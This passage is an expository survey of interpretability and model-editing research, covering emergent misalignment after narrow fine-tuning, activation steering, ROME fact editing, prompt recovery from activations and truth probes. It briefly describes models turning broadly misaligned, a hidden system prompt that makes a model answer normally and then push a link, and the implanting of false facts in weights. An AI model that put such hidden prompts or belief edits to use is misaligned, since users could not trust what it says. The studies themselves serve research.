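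Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more prone to it. The models usually mastered the narrow task before their behavior elsewhere got worse, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters. Both claims could be true if many models show the effect under some settings but few show it consistently.

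In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two sets of examples. With the lengths matched, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad conduct repeatedly. This weakens the case that narrow training gives a model a stable bad character, and adds to the evidence that the apparent content of the examples is a poor guide to what a model will learn from them.

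*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tries to make the comparison more reliable by testing each model before and after the narrow training, pairing every harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart, and scoring eight kinds of misconduct separately from lost ability. According to the paper, it is still contested why the effects of narrow training data spread to a model's broader conduct.

### Whether separately trained networks come out alike

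Separately trained networks often have a good deal in common inside, which suggests that the starting weights don't leave a deep mark on every network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different designs, goals and even kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that larger models and more varied training drive the convergence. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences would be like those shadows, and a model that learned enough from either would arrive at the same account of the reality behind them.

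To compare two networks, researchers usually give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Relabelling doesn't affect this comparison. For example, the three two-weight networks give the inputs 1, 2 and 4 different hidden values, but in each network 2 lies closer to 1 than to 4.

Two plausible reasons for networks to converge are that they learn about the same world and that gradient training tends to settle on structurally simple solutions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses the second, called a simplicity bias. The two-weight network suggests a third reason. If training starts from small weights, the difference it preserves is also small. Starts at (0.1, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.1) both end within 0.002 of (1, 1), so their hidden values are practically the same.

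By 2026 there was strong evidence that representations converge in some way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "overwhelming", but adds that there is no agreement on what they converge to and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

Large models might look alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) retested that hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets the results to mean that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as representations get larger. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calibrates its measures to correct for such correlations. It still found agreement in how items relate to each other, both among close neighbors and across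 the whole set, and this agreement generally grew with the models' capacity. But the agreement weakened as the measure required distances to match more exactly.

That result helps explain how convergence and subliminal learning can both be real. Two models may both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks, yet use different directions in activation space for "cat". Comparing each concept's neighbors in the two models would reveal the shared structure, but a list of numbers that nudges one model along its "cat" direction would have almost no effect on the other.

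*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects to the philosophical part of the hypothesis, but not to the measured agreement between models. Even if all models converged, this would show that they share a statistical model of their data, and it would take a further argument to infer a single underlying reality. Convergence also would not settle what any given activation represents. The paper argues that this requires a criterion based on what a system does with a representation, which similarity scores do not supply.

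*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) challenges the assumption that good outputs imply well-organized internals. It compares small networks that each draw a single image. Some evolved through an open-ended process, and others learned to draw the same image through ordinary gradient training. Each hidden unit in such a network produces its own image, which shows how the network assembles the final picture. The internals of the evolved and trained networks looked very different even though their outputs matched.

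Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks as fractured and entangled. *Fractured* means that a network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, as if it drew the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. *Entangled* means that pieces with unrelated functions interfere with one another. The evolved networks had much less of both. Relabelling cannot turn one kind of network into the other, so the difference in organization is real, like the difference between computing (a + b)(a − b) and computing a² − b².

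Networks that draw one image differ greatly from language models, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Their finding does not contradict the evidence for convergence, because they compared networks produced by two different methods, whereas most studies of convergence compare networks that all come from gradient training. Those networks could well resemble one another and be fractured in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues also note that research on learned representations mostly looks at the final layer, where networks with the same task are most likely to be similar. Comparing final layers can miss differences in how the earlier layers produce the result, and those differences matter to anyone who wants to change one behavior without disturbing others.

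## Changing activations and weights by hand

Someone with full access to a network can change it without training by writing numbers directly into its activations during a run or its weights between runs.

### Making a steering vector

Activation steering usually starts from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions, each about one kind of behavior. In their example for honesty, the question is whether the sky is often blue. They built each vector in four steps:

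1. Append the honest answer, "Yes", to the question, run the model, and record the activation at the answer in one chosen layer. Then do the same with "No".
2. Subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Average these differences over 250 questions. The average is the steering vector *v*.
4. When the model receives a new question, add λv to its activation in that layer, so that *h* becomes h + λv. The number λ sets the strength.

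Suppose activations had only two numbers. If one pair of texts gives (4, 1) and (1, 0), and another gives (6, 0) and (3, 1), the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (3, 0). The differences in the second number were accidental, and they cancel out. With λ = 1, steering adds the average difference to a new activation of (2, 5), giving (5, 5).

Prompts and training examples affect an activation only through the network's own computation, whereas researchers add a steering vector to the activation directly. They can also replace the activation entirely. The layer then holds exactly the numbers they chose, and so would a layer of the same size in any other network. This fixes a state regardless of the network's structure, which Maturana thought impossible. Adding a vector fixes only the size and direction of the change, and Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no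 prompt would produce the resulting state.

A researcher who edits numbers inside a network sets their values only at the point of the edit. The same edit can have opposite effects in later layers, depending on the rest of the network's state. Suppose one of those layers multiplies the edited number by a second number, as attention layers do with some of their inputs. Adding 3 to the edited number raises the product by 15 if the second number is 5, and lowers it by 15 if the second number is −5.

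### Turning up the strength

A weak steering vector may have no visible effect, and a very strong one ruins the text. One likely reason is that transformers rescale the activation vector before each layer uses it. Rescaled to a length of 1, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 to the first number before rescaling gives (0.83, 0.55), and adding 27 gives (0.99, 0.13). The larger addition shrinks the second number to about a sixth of what it would have been, even though only the first number was changed before rescaling. If the second number carried the user's question, the later layers receive very little of that information.

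*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method was used to bring one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Steering too strongly in earlier layers eventually made the concept itself appear less, while in later layers the concept mostly kept getting stronger.

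In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded to the steering vectors at standard settings. Raising the steering strength λ to 8 shifted nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### Inputs that respond in reverse

Braun and colleagues tested their vectors on Llama-2-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favored the answer that showed the behavior, with and without steering. Steering moved the model toward that answer on average, but away from it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviors to 50% for the least reliable. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already described such inputs as "anti-steerable" and found that they made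 up almost half of many datasets. Steering in the wrong direction does not always change the answer, since a model that would have said "Yes" with 95% probability may still say it with 90%.

The averaging step helps explain the reversals. If one question's difference is (3, 0) and another's is (−2, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), which points the wrong way for the second question. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better, with fewer reversals, when the differences in a dataset pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, the model may have no single direction for the behavior, and then no λ will suit every input.

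Steering vectors are unreliable partly because of irrelevant features of the answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to favor certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training pairs are balanced. It also notes that behaviors that were hard to steer in a Llama model tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model, which suggests that the datasets contribute to the problem at least as much as the networks do.

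A vector that steers a behavior may be only one of several that can. Braun and colleagues made several vectors from the same questions by changing the prompt format. Some pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet vectors from the different formats steered about equally well on average.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score reduces more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5 overall, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

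Asking the model to include the concept worked best, averaging 0.894. LoRA adapters scored 0.615, steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break each activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, can serve as a steering vector.

Prompting works better than changing a model's internals directly because developers have trained these models extensively to follow instructions. A prompt draws on what the network has learned about turning a request into a suitable answer, while an average difference between activations is calculated without regard to how the later layers will process it.

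Researchers can correct for this by training the vector. They freeze the model's weights, run the model with the vector added, and adjust the vector to reduce the error in the output. This is feedback, as with the room heater, and it narrowed the gap considerably. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift scored 0.867 on the *AxBench* concepts and a LoRA adapter scored 0.914, under a somewhat different test procedure. Sparse autoencoders also improved, and came close to the LoRA score, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled examples to select and name the features.

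By 2026, trained vectors could sometimes outperform prompts. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength along with the vector and applied it to only four tokens of the prompt in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Their best version scored 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.060 for prompting. It also scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B, but lower on Gemma-2-9B.

Steering also made the Qwen model worse at other tasks. Without steering, it solved 97% of a set of school arithmetic problems. It solved 93% when a prompt asked it to bring in a concept as well, 79% with the four-token vector, and about 7% with a vector applied to every token. However, vectors remained more effective than prompts when the user's instruction told the model to avoid the concept.

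The broadest comparison so far, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, covers 23 methods and measures side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and more. No activation steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. A-PSR is a trained method that varies its strength from token to token, and the first two columns use the same scale of 0 to 2 as *AxBench*:

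| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

The last column gives results for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Adding the same difference of averages brought out the concept as strongly in these languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61.

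Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's results on unrelated tests. The improvement disappeared or turned into a loss when they reversed the vector, so mild disturbance alone doesn't explain it. They suggest that the model's directions for different concepts overlap. If so, steering one concept will usually affect others.

### A model that changes course while steered

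Adding a steering vector at every token doesn't always determine the whole answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and school topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

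McKenzie and colleagues chose each feature's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 on average. They counted a recovery only if the model openly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8% of the 4,877. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses that several models gave without steering contained a restart. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate, 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

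Recovery of this kind is rare even in the largest model, and it occurs in a narrow range of steering strengths. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering mostly produced repetitive text. The count excludes cases where a model returns to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these with a second judge, but it gave high scores to answers that human raters scored low, so they didn't rely on it.

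To find what inside the model contributes to restarts, the researchers looked for features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question, and found 26. Silencing all of them cut the rate of restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while silencing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. About half of the 26 were more active on text that did match the question, and silencing either half alone reduced recoveries, so the set is not just a detector for off-topic text.

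A prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and restarts that improved the answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They also trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

Off-topic text alone can make the model restart its answer, so explaining these restarts doesn't require the model to monitor its own activations and detect the interference. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic text from steered runs and gave it to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's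 restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore hinders recovery from the off-topic text. Unlike researchers in self-report experiments, McKenzie and colleagues did not ask the model whether something was interfering with it.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterward, since the vector is still being applied. Relevant text to continue from helps, because each new token depends on the text so far as well as on the vector. In 447 cases, steered continuations with no text before them got an average relevance score of 8.7. Starting from relevant text written by the unsteered model raised this to 30.4, but the text that the steered model wrote after its own restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary continuation explains about half of the improvement. But they count a case as resistance only if the answer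 improves, so the 447 cases probably include only restarts that went well, which could explain some of the rest.

Such resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety, because the model cannot tell the two apart.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

The best-known method for editing a single fact in a model's weights is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one matrix. Developers can also implant a new belief by training a model on documents that assert it, which changes weights throughout the network.

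Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored a single activation to its original value, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each position separately.

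ROME treats one matrix *W* in such a layer as a memory. The layer turns the subject into a vector *k*, the key, and the matrix turns the key into a vector *v*, the value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that turns the Space Needle's key k\* into a new value v\*. The editor finds v\* by a search that adjusts it until the model answers "Paris". The new matrix is

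Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here *C* describes the directions in which keys from ordinary text tend to lie, and including it makes the edit interfere with other memories as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v\*.

A small example shows what happens to other keys. Suppose *W* is just the pair of weights (2, 1), the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the editor wants to change its value from 2 to 5. Ignoring *C*, the new weights are (5, 1):

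| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | 2 | 5 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | 1 | 1 |

The similar key gets 80% of the change. The editor wants this if the key comes from a rewording of the same question, but not if it belongs to another building in Seattle.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, assuming that a fact is best edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. If it were right, edits to a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero in most other layers.

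They also tested what predicts an edit's success across all the layers they tried. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing had little left to predict, because edits scored above 96% on average in every layer but the last. But those high scores are also evidence against the assumption, since many of the facts seemed to be stored in layers other than the ones edited. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can plausibly outweigh the others.

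Hase and colleagues then made the editing task as similar to causal tracing as possible by requiring the edit to restore the *correct* answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Causal tracing can therefore help explain how a model recalls a fact without being a guide to changing it.

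### What carries over from an edited fact

The equation Ŵk\* = v\* guarantees the value for one key in one layer, but not that the model will treat the new fact as true elsewhere. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test this. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an editor gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does, and should name the same person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Drawing up such a list takes some judgment, because a new sibling would presumably have the same mother, and perhaps the model's answer about the sibling's mother should change.

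Current methods do poorly in both respects. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Facts whose keys were closer to the edited fact's key were damaged more, as in the small example. Huang and colleagues propose a method that accounts for both kinds of neighboring fact and rejects edits that look likely to fail, which improved these measures by at least 7%.

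Edited models have particular trouble with questions that combine two facts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME on layer 5 of GPT-J to change facts, for example making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. After edits like this, the model gave the new answer to a reworded question 92.5% of the time, but it correctly answered only 28.3% of questions that needed a further step, such as which country the tallest building is in. When the edit changed the fact needed for the second step, such as placing the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the model correctly answered only 3.9%.

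He and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the layers. To answer directly, the model must first identify the tallest building as the Burj Khalifa and then look up its country in a later layer. By the time it has the name, it is past layer 5, where the fact was edited. Editing layer 20 instead raised the score for second-step edits to 10%, but the model then often failed to recall the new fact when the question was reworded. The prompts also discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning. A model that wrote down "Burj Khalifa" first would process the name again from the bottom layer, and might well do better.

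Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average score on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But in a separate test, it also reduced the model's accuracy on facts about similar subjects from 76% to 17% and made its text much more repetitive.

An edit's success rate depends on how it is tested. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits succeed less often when the questions are phrased naturally, when the model answers in its own words, or when many edits are made in sequence. In the original RippleEdits tests, the best-performing method stated the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

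## Recovering a state and finding what it represents

Changing a network only requires choosing some numbers and writing them in, while reading one requires working back from measurements to the state that produced them. That calculation often has an exact answer, but an observer who has recovered a state may still not know what it represents.

### Two rooms and one display

A system is *observable* if someone who knows how it works can calculate its internal state from its inputs and outputs. In the two-room example, the first room keeps half of its extra warmth every hour and the second keeps 80%. Suppose the heating is off and a display shows only the first room. Its hourly readings might be 4 degrees above the outdoor temperature, then 2, then 1. The second room could be at any temperature, and no further readings will narrow it down, because the second room (x₂) never affects the first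 (x₁).

Now suppose the display shows only the sum of the two. That looks less informative, but two readings are enough. If the sum is 14 at the start and 10 an hour later, then

x₁ + x₂ = 14

0.5 x₁ + 0.8 x₂ = 10

and the only solution is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 10. (The rank test for controllability has a counterpart for observability, which uses the rows C and CA, where C describes what the display adds up.) If both rooms cooled at the same rate, the second reading would be a fixed fraction of the first and would reveal nothing new.

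The calculation needs the fractions 0.5 and 0.8, which the display doesn't show. If the rooms kept 0.6 and 0.8 of their warmth instead, readings of 14 and 10 would mean that they started at 6 and 8. An observer who knew only that there were two rooms, each keeping a constant fraction, could usually work out both the fractions and the starting values from four readings. But the observer couldn't tell from any number of readings which room was which, since swapping the rooms leaves the sum unchanged.

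### What a transcript reveals

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are observable. They treat the text in the model's context window as its state. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. A reader who sees all the text from the start therefore knows the state, and that text and the model's weights determine the activations. A reader who missed the opening also knows the state once the model has written enough to fill the window. The proof is short because the state and the output are both text.

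Someone who has a transcript but no access to the model's weights knows that only one sequence of activations fits the transcript, but not what those activations are.

The result fails if the provider puts a hidden system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's text. Different hidden prompts can then produce different activations but the same visible text. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 possible hidden prompts of one token each, with the models always picking the most likely next token. Even after 100 tokens of output, about 35% of the hidden prompts still gave identical text in GPT-2, and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. Real system prompts are much longer and probably affect the text more, but there are far more of them to tell apart.

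An observer can tell hidden prompts apart more reliably by choosing the input. With 1,000 possible hidden prompts in GPT-2, an input optimized to separate them cut the largest group with identical output to about 1% of the prompts, although this input was a list of numbers rather than text a user could type. Outputs that have matched so far may still differ later. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B answer a question about the dangers of language models in exactly its usual words and then recommend a link.

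### Recovering the prompt from the activations

Activations reveal much more than the text a model writes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a transformer gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token, which makes the map from prompts to those activations *injective*. Mishra and colleagues built their theorem about steering on this proof, and both rest on the same fact about real-analytic functions.

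Because of that fact, the proof needs only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, giving those tokens different encodings separates them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can carry the differing token's encoding to the last position. Training changes the weights, but it almost surely doesn't move them into the vanishingly small set where two prompts would match. As with steering, the proof does not cover ReLU units or rounding.

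Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for exceptions in real models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, both far above the one-millionth threshold for a match.

They then turned the theorem into a method for recovering a prompt. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer, and it uses the fact that information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones:

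1. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. Run the model on one candidate token after another until the result matches the recorded activation.
2. Keep that token, and try candidates for the second position in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "a b", this method takes at most six tries. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million tries, although there are 50,000²⁰ such prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of this length from GPT-2 Small without an error, including some random strings. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt, but using gradients to pick likely candidates cut this to 28 seconds on average. The method also works with noise if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

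In principle, the last token's activation alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that, even if that is right, a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' exact words.

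The theorem seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. They define a sentence's meaning as the class of all sentences that put the model in the same state, and they write that many sentences share each state. If "the same" means exactly equal, the theorem implies that nearly every transformer it covers has only one sentence in each class. "It is raining in Paris" and "In Paris it is raining" would then have different meanings. The definition itself is consistent, because it allows any deterministic function, including ones that merge sentences, but the claim that many sentences share a state is wrong for these networks.

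A looser version of the idea is still possible. It would group sentences that lead to nearly the same probabilities for what comes next, but someone would have to decide how close the probabilities must be. The experiments with hidden prompts are also unaffected, because they concern the step from activations to text, where many states can lead to the same word. Liu and colleagues found that each hidden prompt had its own sequence of activations even when the text was identical, as the theorem predicts.

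### Everything that follows from the prompt

If the activations *h* identify the prompt *s*, they also determine everything that anyone could compute from it. For any property Z = f(s), no uncertainty remains once *h* is known, so

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) = H(Z)

which is the most information that anything can carry about *Z*. This is true of the language of the text, the number of letters in it, whether that number is odd, and how the text would read backward. It would be absurd to conclude that the model represents all of these.

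Hewitt and Liang (2019) noted in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned rather than how the network organizes information.

Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a meaningless task as well. In the real task, the probe had to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random label, so that "cat" might always count as label 17. The probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control:

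| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on meaningless labels, so its part-of-speech score is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second.

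*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. Its own probe scored 74% on random labels, and the paper disputes that this makes the probe bad. The injectivity theorem supports the objection, because the labels, once assigned, depend only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode a property. That is reasonable if "encode" means the property is much easier to read off than an arbitrary one, but a control task cannot show that information is absent.

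A control also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes outscored these controls, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

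### Information that is present and information that is used

A property that is easy to read from a network's internal states may still play no part in what the network does next. This matters most when researchers want to know whether a model treats a statement as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe retesting truth probes built by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes had been right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but none of the test sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

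Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by changing that information in the model's activations and looking at the output. Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023 with a direction in activation space that separated true statements from false ones. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, shifted its activations toward "false", and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" with and without the shift. The shift led models to treat true statements as false, and the opposite shift led them to treat false statements as true.

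This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the direction affects the answer. But it doesn't show that the model has one general marker for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negated sentences about cities.

### Criteria for a representation

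One tradition in philosophy holds that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why this view makes probes look important, using the example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of the board from the network's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But if carrying information were enough for representation, nearly every transformer would represent how its prompt reads backward. An older difficulty is that a representation can be wrong, whereas on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, nothing carries the information that there is a fire unless there is one.

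Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes three criteria, each with a test:

- *Information.* A probe can predict the property from the activations, including on inputs that it was not trained on.
- *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher edits the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect.
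- *Misrepresentation.* The activations can be wrong about the property. To test for an actual error, a researcher edits them toward the correct value and checks whether the output improves.

For the use test, suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the edit makes the model uncertain whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move toward 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also hurt performance on the task, but it would suggest that the edit had changed something else, such as the tense. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give about the same results before and after the edit.

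Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Harding acknowledges that nobody can carry out these tests in full, because a researcher can't train every plausible probe or check every other property. The evidence therefore comes in degrees. When two properties always occur together, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

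Herrmann and Levinstein require more, because they want to know when a state counts as something like a belief. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy requires that what a probe finds be mostly true where the model can be expected to know the answer. Coherence requires that it be consistent, so that a model that accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France". Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects such as cities and numbers.

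They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough. A marker for "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy both criteria on the settled facts that researchers use for testing. Showing that a model uses a representation is also harder for beliefs than for grammar, because true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write very different things.

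Researchers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since a state that marks statements as true or false can always mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's success or failure by itself. The paper also objects that Harding makes claims about representations less general by tying each representation to a particular task.

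### A temperature that the controller ignores

Suppose a small network controls the heating in two rooms. It stores both rooms' temperatures in its activations and turns the heating on when the first room is below 20 degrees. The weight from the second temperature to the output is zero.

| Property | Can a probe recover it? | Does editing it change the heating? |
|---|---|---|
| First room's temperature | Yes | Yes |
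| Second room's temperature | Yes | No |
| Average of the two | Yes | Only if the edit changes the first temperature |

By Harding's criteria, the network represents the first temperature, provided the network can be wrong about it, but not the second. A control task would not reveal this difference, because a simple linear probe reads the second temperature perfectly and would do badly on random labels, so it would count as highly selective. The average shows why an edit to one property should leave others unchanged. If someone lowers both stored temperatures and the heating comes on, the network may seem to use the average, but a probe for the first temperature would show that this temperature had changed too.

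In this network, anyone can check that the weight is zero. In a large model, an edit that has no effect is weaker evidence that the information is unused, because the model might use it on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a different controller might use the second thermometer only when the first one fails.

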